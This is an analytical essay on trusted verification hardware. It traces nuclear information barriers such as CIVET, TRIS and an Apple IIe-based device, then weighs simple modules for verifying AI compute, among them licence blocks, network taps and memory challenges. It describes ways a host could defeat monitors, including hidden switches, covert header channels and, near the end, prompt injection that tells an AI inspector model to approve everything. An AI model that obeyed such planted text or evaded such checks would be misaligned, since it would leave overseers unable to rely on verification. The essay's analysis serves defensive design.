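Some barriers check attributes, such as whether the object contains at least an agreed amount of plutonium. Others compare the spectrum with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one inspectors picked at random from a missile. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), comparing against a template takes only a simple detector and a few minutes, while checking attributes can take several hours. But the template is secret, and somebody has to store it safely between inspections.

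### Authentication and certification

An information barrier has to pass both authentication, in which the inspector gains confidence that the device gives true answers, and certification, in which the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use near warheads and leaks no information. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to showing that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others.

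In practice the two tests conflict. The host wants to examine the device before it goes near a warhead, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. After an inspection, the inspector would like to take the device apart, but the host doesn't want to let it go because it has just measured a warhead.

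Random selection helps with this, and *Authentication of Radiation Measurement Systems for Non-Proliferation* (2001) lists it among the standard tools. If there are ten identical devices, the inspector can choose one to measure the warhead and take another home to dismantle, because the second has never been exposed to secret information. A host that had doctored only one of the ten would have a 10 per cent chance of it being used on the warhead. If the host had doctored all ten, the inspector would have to recognise the change during the teardown to catch it.

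### Hidden switches

The inspector's main worry is a hidden switch that makes a device give false results in a real inspection but correct ones in every test. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007), in *Trusted Processor*, discuss this problem from both the host's and the inspector's side. Most of them worked at the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, which had evaluated a processor built by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, and was designing its own. They thought complete documentation would expose any switch in the software. It would not expose one in the hardware, because no available document shows what is in the silicon of a commercial chip.

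Vavrek and colleagues built a hidden switch in software to see whether they could catch it. In their example, the two sides have agreed to inspect a warhead on a Friday between 2 and 3 pm, and during that hour the host's code counts a random 10 per cent of the gamma rays twice. The host can remove 10 per cent of the nuclear material from each warhead and still pass. The code replaces functions in a widely used software library while the program runs, so the inspection program's own files are unchanged and their hash still matches.

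To catch this, the inspector runs the device through a secret series of random settings, including false dates, before handing it over. After the inspection, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results. The method caught both attacks that Vavrek and colleagues tried. But it would miss a switch triggered by a secret 128-bit value, as would ordinary testing of a network tap.

Removing functions is a more reliable defence against some switches. A device with no clock can't be programmed to misbehave at a particular time, but it could still react to the object it is measuring. A host could put a faint extra radiation source in the container as a signal, and shielding wouldn't help because the detector has to measure radiation from the container. A network tap has the same weakness, since the host controls the traffic it must read.

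### From CIVET to the UK-Norway barrier

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started work on one of the first information barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. It checked attributes with custom software and no general-purpose operating system. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET verified real warheads and warhead components in American exercises and demonstrations. The measurement worked, but these exercises could not show whether a rival would have believed the result.

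Later devices were more complicated. For talks between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes, using four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. The talks ended in 2002 without leading to inspections. The system's successor used Windows XP to collect data, although the barrier was a simple 8-bit chip.

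Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It compares an object with a template and divides the work between two computers in a tamper-proof case. One handles the secret spectrum, and the other handles what the inspector may see. In the first version, the instrument that sorts the detector's pulses by energy was outside the case, so anyone who could reach it could change or copy the data before the protected computers received them. Weber, Strother and colleagues call this arrangement undesirable for security in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*. A logic chip inside the case also held data that the software checks did not cover.

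The next version moved the pulse sorting onto an FPGA inside the case. That fixed one weakness, but the inspectors then had to authenticate the FPGA. *A Modular Approach To Trusted System Design For Arms Control Treaty Verification* reviews 20 years of such work at Sandia. Designers there had often let one commercial processor control the whole system, so both sides had to be sure it did only its agreed tasks. The paper suggests splitting the system into modules. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, go further by having the hardware and its built-in software supplied separately, with the host providing the hardware that handles secrets.

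The Russian designers put more effort into making their processor easy to inspect. They used circuit boards with only two layers, so an inspector could see every track without an X-ray. They wrote the software in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction, and used no operating system. They rejected ready-made computer boards as too opaque. An FPGA seemed to them the best fit, but they expected it to take a long time to develop.

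The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them developed a barrier together. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a substitute for weapons material that reveals no weapons secrets. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners published the circuit diagrams and the software, but the device relied on an ordinary commercial microcontroller, and a circuit diagram doesn't show what is inside a chip.

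| Device | What it checks | Main processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attributes | 16-bit Intel 186, with an FPGA | Custom |
| Six-attribute system | Attributes | 32-bit Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | Template | 32-bit 586 | DOS and custom programs |
| UK-Norway | Attributes | 8-bit ATmega2560 at 16 MHz | Custom and published |
| Kütt and Glaser's device | Template | 8-bit 6502 at 1 MHz | Custom and published, on an Apple IIe |

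Kütt and Glaser observe that most teams on these projects praised simplicity but few achieved it. Their own first attempt, in 2015, also fell short because it ran Linux on a processor whose design was secret.

### A home computer as an inspection device

For their second attempt, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. They added two circuit cards of their own. One supplies the detector with high voltage, and the other turns each gamma ray's pulse into a number between 0 and 255.

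The program counts how often each number occurs and stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate. It then corrects the energy scale and merges the 256 channels into 12 bins. Finally, it compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, by adding (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the 12 bins.

If a template bin holds 10,000 counts, chance alone will typically move a new measurement by about 100, which adds 1 to the total. A genuine object should therefore score around 12. A bin that is off by 1,000 adds 100, the pass mark Kütt and Glaser chose for their demonstration. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the pair another 150 times. The scores clearly distinguished the cobalt source alone from the pair. The system needed about 4,000 bytes of software and less than 1,500 bytes of additional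 memory.

The cleverest decision was to make the task easier by comparing 12 bins instead of finding the individual peaks in a spectrum. Kryukov and colleagues wanted to find the peaks, and specified a processor capable of at least 100 million calculations a second on numbers with decimal fractions. The 6502 can only add and subtract small whole numbers, but that is enough to compare the bins.

### Small or old?

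Kütt and Glaser argue that the 6502 can be trusted partly because it is small and slow. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so inspectors know what every part should do. A processor this limited also has little capacity to run a hidden program alongside the real one.

The other reason is its age. An engineer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a switch to defeat an inspection device that nobody would design for another forty years. This is a good reason to trust the original design, but it doesn't apply to a newly made chip, because a factory that receives an order for treaty modules can guess what they are for, however few transistors they have. The FPGA proposals try to restore some of this protection by hiding the chip's purpose from the factory, but an FPGA maker in the 2020s at least knows that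 such treaties are under discussion.

The age argument also requires proof that the chip is old. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and total output may be as high as ten billion. A host could also put a modern die in an old package. At 28 nm, a die the size of the original, 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, has room for tens of millions of transistors. Kütt and Glaser planned to look at ways to establish a chip's age and to use X-rays to compare the chip with the known circuit.

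The rest of the machine needs checking too, because the two cards are new and a switch in the part that converts pulses to numbers could falsify the data before they reach the old processor. Relying on age protects only the old components, while a small transistor count makes any part easier to check.

### The reviewers' verdict

Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier. To be viable, a barrier had to satisfy both sides: the host must accept measurements of secret objects, and the inspector must have high confidence in the answer, which could require access to the device afterwards. In an article from Princeton University (2019), Glaser explains that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can produce a green light whenever it wants. Five years later, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication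 "an open problem".

New START avoided the problem by allowing only simple neutron counters, used mainly to confirm that certain objects on missiles or bombers were not nuclear. Inspectors tested that the counters responded to a test source but did little or nothing to check their software for tampering.

This history is now used as an argument against shared chips for AI. The 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which proposes avoiding them, quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. The link leads not to a review but to a 2016 research paper by Kemp and colleagues that proposes its own method for verifying warheads. The statement therefore serves as a premise for that proposal and carries less weight than a survey of the evidence would. Kütt and Glaser and Vavrek and colleagues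 made similar assessments, although they too were promoting new methods.

Some physicists gave up on trusted electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) compared objects using neutrons and detectors whose droplets turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host can load the detectors beforehand with the negative of the expected image. A genuine object then adds the matching positive, and the inspector sees an even result that reveals nothing about the design. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) justify a similar passive sensor by pointing out that someone can alter a chip below the level of its transistors.

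The record is discouraging, but politics explains some of it, which weakens it as evidence against a simple module. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, recalls that Sandia built TRADS, an earlier barrier, for START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded. Governments had little reason to settle their remaining doubts about a device that no treaty required.

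The projects also left much of the chip inspection undone. Brotz lists eight comparisons that inspectors need tools for, from checking software against its requirements to checking a finished circuit board against its layout. None of the eight compares the inside of a chip with its layout, a comparison Puschner and colleagues made in 2023. Brotz noted that many of the tools were still research projects or did not exist. Some now exist, including the FPGA file checks by Cahill and colleagues and the AI-written proofs of software. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a single device and asked two rivals to accept the result.

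### A warhead and a data link

An AI module has to do much more than an information barrier. The table compares Kütt and Glaser's device with a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, an eighth of the 100 gigabytes a second in the earlier example. As before, the tap sends one 32-byte hash for each gigabyte.

| | 6502 barrier | Network tap |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken in | About 2,000 bytes a second | 12.5 billion bytes a second |
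| Time to take in 262,144 bytes | About 131 seconds | 21 microseconds |
| Output | 1 bit per inspection | 400 bytes a second |
| Period of use | Minutes, with inspectors present | Years, mostly unattended |
| Devices needed | A few | Possibly thousands |

The tap has to take in about six million times as much data per second. The link delivers as much data as a whole warhead measurement in 21 microseconds, during which the 6502's clock ticks 21 times, so a tap cannot be as small as a 6502. If a tap has 50,000 standard cells with an average of at least four transistors each, it has at least 200,000 transistors, roughly 50 times as many as the 6502. That is close to the size of the Intel 386 in the six-attribute system. But a 386 runs whatever software it is given, while most of a tap's circuit would repeat one fixed calculation.

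The tap's job is easier in one respect, because a hash either matches the data or it doesn't, so no tolerance is needed. Radioactive decay is random, so a warhead never produces exactly the same spectrum twice, and a small amount of cheating can hide within the tolerance this requires. The verifier can also have samples of the original data tested later, whereas an inspector can never look at a warhead's spectrum.

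A device that outputs only yes or no can still leak secrets about a warhead. Kryukov and colleagues realised that the time a processor takes to reach its answer could hint at the isotopes in the sample, so their device always shows the result after the same interval. A tap should likewise send its hashes on a fixed schedule. Kryukov's team also refused to mask leaks with radio noise, because a transmitter in the device would arouse suspicion. Davidad suggests this kind of noise for AI modules. The Russian team's objection seems sound to me when the two sides are rivals, and good shielding would be easier for both to accept.

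Custody matters as much for a tap as for an information barrier. Brotz treats whichever party last had sole control of a device as its supplier, even if the device is an ordinary commercial product. An FPGA bought from a neutral distributor therefore counts as supplied by the host if it spends a night in the host's storeroom. A tap's transceiver, which turns light into bits before the logic hashes them, is a close counterpart to TRIS's exposed pulse sorter. Inspecting the logic but trusting the transceiver would repeat Sandia's mistake.

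Brotz recommends developing the inspection methods alongside the device, with one organisation secretly altering designs and another trying to find the changes. For an AI module, the two rivals could take those roles. Each would learn, before having to rely on its inspectors, how often they miss a change or raise a false alarm.

Arms control has often managed without trusted electronics. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty, though inspections under the treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly used simple measurements. Those treaties limited things that inspectors and satellites could count, such as missiles. Counting AI chips would also be useful, but it can't show what the chips are computing. Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems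 grew out of a weaker one, which suggests starting with a module that records very little.

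## What can a module this simple do?

A module that records very little might only measure electricity. The most ambitious proposals would have it repeat part of the accelerators' work. Most of what researchers have proposed falls into six functions, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

| Function | Data taken in | Logic | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
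| Measuring power | 16 kilobits a second | A few thousand gates and a sensor | How hard the accelerators are working | What they are working on |
| Counting and expiring a licence | Under 1,000 bits per licence | About 9,000 gates | That use stays within an allowance | What the host used it for |
| Capping bandwidth | 10 to 800 gigabits a second, but only the volume matters | A few thousand gates and two transceivers | That groups of accelerators exchange little data | What happens inside each group |
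| Hashing traffic | 1 to 800 gigabits a second | 48,000 to 4.3 million gates | That records produced later match what crossed the link | What the records mean |
| Reading samples of memory | Kilobytes per test | Tens of thousands of gates | What the memory held at one moment | What it held before and after |
| Re-running a share of the work | Up to hundreds of gigabytes a second | About a billion transistors | That the declared program gave the declared result | Whether the agreement allowed it |

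### Measuring power

A power meter samples the voltage and current at a rack of accelerators and turns them into numbers. At 1,000 16-bit readings a second, it takes in 2,000 bytes a second, which a chip made on even the oldest trailing node can handle. Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe received data from its radiation detector at about the same rate.

Petrie and Aarne like power readings because they are hard for a host to falsify without physically altering the equipment, and they mention a flexHEG prototype that already uses them. The readings can also help show what kind of work the machines are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an experiment in which Hausenloy and Li gave a language model data on power, temperature and memory use, and it classified the work as training a model or running one. But that analysis needs a much bigger computer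 than the meter, and a host that knows the test could adjust a forbidden workload until it passes.

A meter is also too coarse to find a small secret project in a busy building. Ten thousand accelerators at 1,200 watts each draw 12 megawatts, so a 1 per cent metering error equals the power used by 100 accelerators. Meters work much better when an agreement requires machines to stand idle, because the host can't run them without drawing power from somewhere.

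### Counting and expiring a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes small circuits called security blocks that stop an accelerator unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. Each block works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, or nonce, and sends it to the authority that grants permission, probably through the chip's owner.
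3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds an agreed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room. An old licence is useless because it contains the wrong nonce. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25. The block also holds no secret key, so taking it apart would not help an attacker forge a licence.

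Checking the signature takes fewer than 9,000 gates, and a whole block has about 40,000 transistors, roughly ten times as many as the 6502. Petrie would put thousands of these blocks inside each accelerator, next to circuits it can't work without, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent as many transistors as the 80 billion in an H100, an Nvidia accelerator.

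A separate module could use the same circuit but would lose that protection. It could only cut off something outside the accelerator, such as a power supply or a network link, and the host might wire around it. The licence scheme fits easily on a trailing node, but enforcing it from a separate module depends heavily on seals and inspections.

Petrie also describes blocks for people who distrust parts of the design. One uses the block's identity number and a count of past licences instead of a random nonce. It records the count in antifuses, a one-way memory found in some FPGAs, and daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits. Doing without a random number generator suits a treaty module, since Becker and colleagues showed that a factory can sabotage one almost invisibly.

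Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce specifies 50 that the licence must contain. After 100 monthly licences, half the secret bits could be public, so an attacker would typically have to guess 25 of the 50. At one guess a second, 2^25 guesses take about a year. But an attacker who could get a fresh nonce every second would find one with no more than 13 unknown bits in a little over half an hour on average, and could then guess those bits in less than two and a half hours. The block would therefore have to limit how often it issues nonces as well as how often it accepts guesses.

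A licence limits how much computation one accelerator does, but an agreement might limit the total computation behind one AI model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each module keep a separate tally for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, and pass the tallies along with the data. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a neighbour, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, the first accelerator would add the neighbour's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate tallies of 2,000 for the first accelerator and 1,000 for the neighbour, the total is correctly 3,000.

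The tallies for a million accelerators take up about 30 megabytes. The usual on-chip memory needs six transistors per bit, so storing the tallies on the module would take about 1.4 billion transistors. Designers could add an ordinary memory chip instead, but inspectors would then have another complicated chip to check.

### Capping bandwidth

Accelerators that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while accelerators that answer users' questions send out fairly little data. A cap on the traffic between groups of accelerators can therefore hinder training while still allowing answers to users.

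Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates how much traffic is needed to answer users. A unit of 256 Nvidia accelerators can produce about 385,000 tokens a second, a token being a short piece of text. The usual format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of labels and punctuation, so the traffic comes to about 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second.

Suppose several units want to train a model with a trillion parameters together. At 16 bits per parameter, each update is 2 terabytes. An 800-gigabit link carries that in 20 seconds, but a 10-gigabit link needs almost 27 minutes. A cap of 10 gigabits a second would make ordinary joint training very slow while leaving plenty of bandwidth for answering users.

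The module only has to count bytes and hold back traffic once the count in any second reaches the limit. A 10-gigabit cable could replace the module, because the cable itself limits the traffic. Inspectors would then have no chip to check, but they would still have to make sure nobody had laid a second cable.

Engineers can reduce a cap's effect by redesigning the training to communicate less. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind presented DiLoCo, a training method that needed 500 times less communication than the standard one in their tests. Spread over 500 steps, 27 minutes is about three seconds a step. A cap also doesn't limit training inside one unit, and units are growing. Cankaya notes that Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and thinks a single planned Nvidia rack could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026.

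### Hashing network traffic

SHA3-256, a standard hash function, reads data in blocks of 1,088 bits and scrambles each block in 24 rounds. A simple circuit, or core, does one round per clock cycle, so at 200 MHz it handles 1,088 ÷ 24 × 200 million bits a second, or about 9 gigabits. The designers of Keccak, the algorithm behind SHA-3, published a core of this kind that uses about 48,000 gates in a 130 nm process.

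| Traffic | Gigabits a second | Cores at 200 MHz | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leaving a 256-accelerator unit | 0.77 | 1 | 48,000 |
| 100-gigabit link, each direction | 100 | 12 | 576,000 |
| 800-gigabit link, each direction | 800 | 89 | 4.3 million |
| An H100's links to its neighbours | 7,200 | 795 | 38 million |
| An H100's own memory traffic | 24,000 | 2,648 | 127 million |

A tap with 50,000 cells, the size used above to estimate inspection times, has room for only one or two cores. Covering both directions of a 100-gigabit link takes 24 cores and more than a million gates, and photographing that many cells at 90 nm could take three or four days instead of four hours. The repetition would help inspectors somewhat, because all 24 cores should look the same. A faster clock would reduce the number of cores needed. Keccak's designers estimated that their core could run at 526 MHz,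 and at that speed five cores could cover each direction.

The tap can send blocks to its 12 cores in turn, and each core hashes its blocks as a separate message. The cores can't share one long message because each block's result depends on the block before it. On a 100-gigabit link, a new block arrives every 10.9 nanoseconds, so each core receives one every 131 nanoseconds. That is enough time, since a core needs 120 nanoseconds to process a block. The tap then hashes the 12 results together. The states would have to write this order into the specification, because the host needs it to reproduce the hash.

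A useful tap needs a little more logic than hashing requires, because it has to find where each packet's headers end and its contents begin. Data centres don't normally keep the headers, which contain addresses and sequence numbers. If the tap hashed the raw stream, the host would have to store every header to reproduce the hash, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage.

The host can also hide messages in packet headers. Some header values are random because an attacker who could predict them might hijack the connection. The host could replace these values with its own data. The timing of packets can carry a message too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes adding an active warden, a device that overwrites the random header values and evens out the timing before passing the traffic on.

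The warden is harder to build than the hashing logic because it has to keep a record of every open connection to translate the replies. According to *A system overview*, the most advanced warden so far was a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody had yet built one in FPGA logic.

If the module worked, it could make smuggling data out of a data centre very slow. Cankaya's rough guess is that a cleaned-up link at the edge of a data centre would leave room for about 100 hidden bits a second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators produces about 100 million tokens a second, and secretly sending out even a thousandth of those would take at least 1.6 million bits a second. The guess needs testing on real traffic, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses a data centre's edge.

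Hashing only makes later changes to the data detectable. Cankaya and colleagues leave all the checking to a separate computer, and the host has to store the data until that computer checks it. For the 256-accelerator unit, that means storing about 8 terabytes a day, which is affordable. For a full 800-gigabit-per-second link, it means more than 8 petabytes a day in each direction, so they propose hashing only random samples of the traffic between accelerators.

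### The receiver problem

Hashing logic works on bits, so a module on an optical fibre must first convert light into bits. On a slow link the light is either on or off, and the receiver needs little more than a light sensor, an amplifier and a circuit that recovers the timing. The fastest links use four levels of brightness and send 53 to 112 billion pulses a second. At that speed the pulses blur into one another, so a signal processor has to estimate which level the sender most likely sent. Recovering the signal is harder still on copper cables, where the fastest signals can lose up to 45 decibels, leaving about one part in 30,000 of their power.

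These signal processors are complicated chips made on new process nodes, and American companies supply most of them. According to *A system overview*, making one trustworthy takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one government has to trust it.

A host could make the log incomplete by altering the receiver to drop every packet that contains a secret marker. The hashing logic would still correctly hash everything it received, and all later checks would succeed because the log would contain no trace of the missing packets.

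One partial answer is an active tap, which receives the traffic and retransmits it. If the hashing logic sits between separate receiving and transmitting chips, a packet that the receiver withholds from the logic can't reach the other side. But a broken tap cuts off everything behind it, and Cankaya estimates that one large unit could earn $100,000 a day.

A passive tap avoids that risk by splitting off some of the light. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can easily understand. But the receiver at the tap gets only 5 or 10 per cent of the light, so it must be more sensitive than an ordinary one. By Cankaya's figures, a 10 per cent share is just about enough at 56 billion pulses a second, but at 112 billion the signal would need amplifying. The main link also loses light, so its weakest connections may start to fail.

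Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on AI verification, is studying this question. According to *A system overview*, Amodo's assessment of tapping methods focuses on lost light, reliability and delay, and Amodo was still testing whether splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. Amodo also tracks progress across the field, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that it graded assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track". Cankaya and colleagues had a design for their tap but no working device, although they expected that a small team could demonstrate one in a few months.

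The easiest way around the receiver problem is to tap slower links. The answers from a 256-accelerator unit fill less than a tenth of a 10-gigabit link, and engineers were building 10-gigabit receivers at 130 nm in the early 2000s. Cankaya allows for real traffic 100 times greater than the estimate, which eight such links could still carry. The states could require the host to route everything that leaves the unit through slow links with simple receivers. The host would lose some speed, but both sides would avoid the most opaque chip in the tap.

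### Reading samples of memory

Besides the traffic entering and leaving an accelerator, a module could check its memory, which shows what the accelerator is working on. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which a module hashes the whole memory at random moments. The host later produces the full contents, along with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. A single SHA-3 core would take 71 seconds to hash an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and the accelerator would have to pause to keep the contents from changing. The module would also have to read the memory through components that the host controls, and the host could use them to supply false contents.

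A memory challenge needs far less logic. The module picks a few random addresses, requests their contents and times the reply. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this method for proving that a machine has erased everything. The host fills its memory with numbers that depend on a secret starting value from the verifier, which leaves no room for anything else. If the host has kept a hidden program in some of that space, it can't return the right numbers when the verifier checks those addresses.

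A dishonest host might try to calculate the missing numbers when asked for them. To prevent this, Amodo makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones, so that recovering a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes. Amodo allows one millisecond for a reply, and its test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time.

These chains make filling the memory slow. Amodo first calculated that filling 130 gigabytes would take 61 hours, because it needed about 2,000 hashes for each number stored. With the memory split into smaller sections, Amodo now estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system. That excludes the disks, which could take more than a day. An early version wiped over 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

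The host does nearly all of this work. The module only has to store a list of addresses and correct answers prepared by another computer, and a thousand address-and-answer pairs fit in about 40 kilobytes. The arithmetic is the same as for teardowns, so 299 random challenges would probably expose a host that had secretly kept 1 per cent of the memory.

But the result applies only to that moment, and only to memory the test covers. Amodo hopes to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped, which is still enough for a small AI model. A nearby machine might also answer in place of the one under test. *A system overview* notes that nobody has yet shown a network probe can tell one server's memory from the next server's by timing alone.

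### Re-running part of the work

A module can repeat some of an accelerator's calculations to check that the accelerator ran the declared program. This is why Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power.

One part in 192 of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors is about 1.1 billion, more than 5,000 times as many as in a module with 50,000 cells. A chip made on an old process could do the arithmetic. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm accelerator, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about four times what this job needs. But a chip like that is itself an accelerator, with all the inspection difficulties that a separate module is supposed to avoid.

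Checking an accelerator's work can take much less computation than repeating it. Accelerators mostly multiply matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and in 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a product without recomputing it. To test whether *AB* = *C*, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and sees whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is less than one in a thousand. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, one test needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

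The checker still has to read all three matrices. With 16-bit numbers, they take up about 400 megabytes together, and a Blackwell chip can do the multiplication in half a millisecond. To keep up, the checker would have to read roughly 800 gigabytes a second, eight times the capacity of an 800-gigabit-per-second link. Accelerators also round their results, so the test must tolerate small differences, and a host could hide small changes within that tolerance.

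It is much easier for a tap to commit to the inputs and outputs first and for a slower machine elsewhere to repeat a random sample of the calculations over hours or days. Reproducing the same rounding requires knowing the accelerator model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the host divided the work. *A system overview* adds the batch size, the number of requests the accelerator handled together. It is the only item on this list that keeps changing while a model serves users.

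### How a simple device can supervise a complex one

The machine that repeats the work does not have to be simple if a simple device can control it. The best-developed example is *TrustGuard* (Ghosh, 2017), a computer architecture designed at Princeton. An untrusted processor does the work, and a small trusted chip called the Sentry sits between it and the outside world. Nothing leaves the computer until the Sentry has checked the calculations behind it.

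The processor helps the Sentry by reporting the result of every instruction. Suppose it adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the answer by 4, and reports 5 and 20. The Sentry already has the 5, so it can check that 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 × 4 = 20 at the same time. If the first reported result is wrong, the first check fails. A fast processor devotes a lot of logic to predicting and reordering its instructions, and the Sentry can leave most of that out. The Sentry also keeps a tree of hashes over the computer's memory, which exposes any stored value that has changed without permission.

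In simulations, a Sentry that ran at half the processor's clock speed and checked up to four instructions per cycle reduced the computer's performance by an average of only 8.5 per cent. *A system overview* reports that the team later built a prototype Sentry on an FPGA using 3,543 lines of hardware code. Parfait's certificate-signing device has about four times as much code, so a formal proof of a module the Sentry's size looks realistic.

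TrustGuard shows that a checker can be much simpler than the processor it checks, but the difference in complexity would probably be smaller for AI chips. Its checker, the Sentry, repeats every calculation and is simpler mainly in the machinery around the arithmetic, whereas arithmetic takes up a much larger share of an AI accelerator. TrustGuard also required modifying the processor to report its results, so the same approach wouldn't work on accelerators already in use. And the Sentry guarantees only that approved software ran correctly, so it would still pass on the output of an approved program that broke the agreement.

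*A system overview* proposes a looser arrangement that works with ordinary accelerators. It splits the job between an instructor, a small device with very little logic, and an executor, a fast machine that nobody has to trust. The instructor receives the host's claim that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. It passes the model and the input to the executor but withholds the claimed output, so a dishonest executor can't simply copy it. The executor runs the calculation and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the claimed output.

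The instructor has to check signatures, manage memory and compare numbers, and a small FPGA can do all three. Its work hardly depends on the executor's speed, so the verifier could replace the executor with a newer machine without redesigning the instructor.

Even if the answer is withheld, a host that had tampered with the executor could store its false answers there in advance and use the input to look up the matching one. The host could also hide the undeclared model in the executor and have it run whenever a secret marker appears in the input. The verifier should therefore supply the executor, keep it off any network and wipe its memory between tests. Each side could also run its own instructor and executor and compare the results.

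### Which chip for which job

A trailing-node chip can measure power, check licences, cap a slow link and issue memory challenges. It can also hash the data leaving a unit of accelerators if the host uses 10-gigabit links. Links of 100 gigabits are borderline. Some send four 25-gigabit streams as simple on-off pulses, and chipmakers have built receivers for those at 28 nm.

Faster links need a modern FPGA, mainly for its transceivers. The 89 cores for an 800-gigabit link would fit in roughly 20 square millimetres even at 130 nm, but a chip that old could not receive data that fast. Cankaya estimates that hashing and reading the headers of a 400-gigabit stream would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000. Even if a data centre with 200,000 accelerators sent out 100 times the expected traffic, the FPGAs and transceivers for its outside links would cost about $885,000,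 or 0.01 per cent of the price of the building and its contents.

Stock exchanges already use FPGA taps at up to 400 gigabits a second to keep complete, precisely timed records of trading, and Deutsche Börse in Germany has dozens. This is strong evidence that such taps can handle traffic at these speeds, but weaker evidence that rivals could trust them. An exchange chooses its own supplier, and a treaty module on a modern FPGA would still depend on the manufacturer's fixed circuits.

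Re-running AI work needs a full computer, and so does judging what the work was for. A computer can apply a fixed rule, comparing hashes, to check whether the host used an approved model. But if the agreement bans using AI to design weapons or run covert propaganda, someone or something has to read the model's inputs and outputs and understand them. Counting and hashing can't distinguish a student's request for a chemical's properties from the same request made by a weapons programme.

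*A system overview* suggests using AI models as inspectors inside a sealed computer. It cites Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Restricting the answers limits what can leak, but the answers can still be wrong. A host could use prompt injection, planting text in its data that instructs the model to approve everything.

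Leaving this judgement to another computer lets the tap go on hashing in the same way for years while the inspecting software improves. The verifier can also apply new software to old records, so a host has to disguise forbidden work from future software as well as today's. But the inspecting computer will be large and complicated, and it will handle the host's most valuable secrets. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo graded the security of such recomputation servers as not on track either, and that nobody had started attacking the recomputation methods to find their weaknesses.

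## Can rivals avoid relying on a shared chip?

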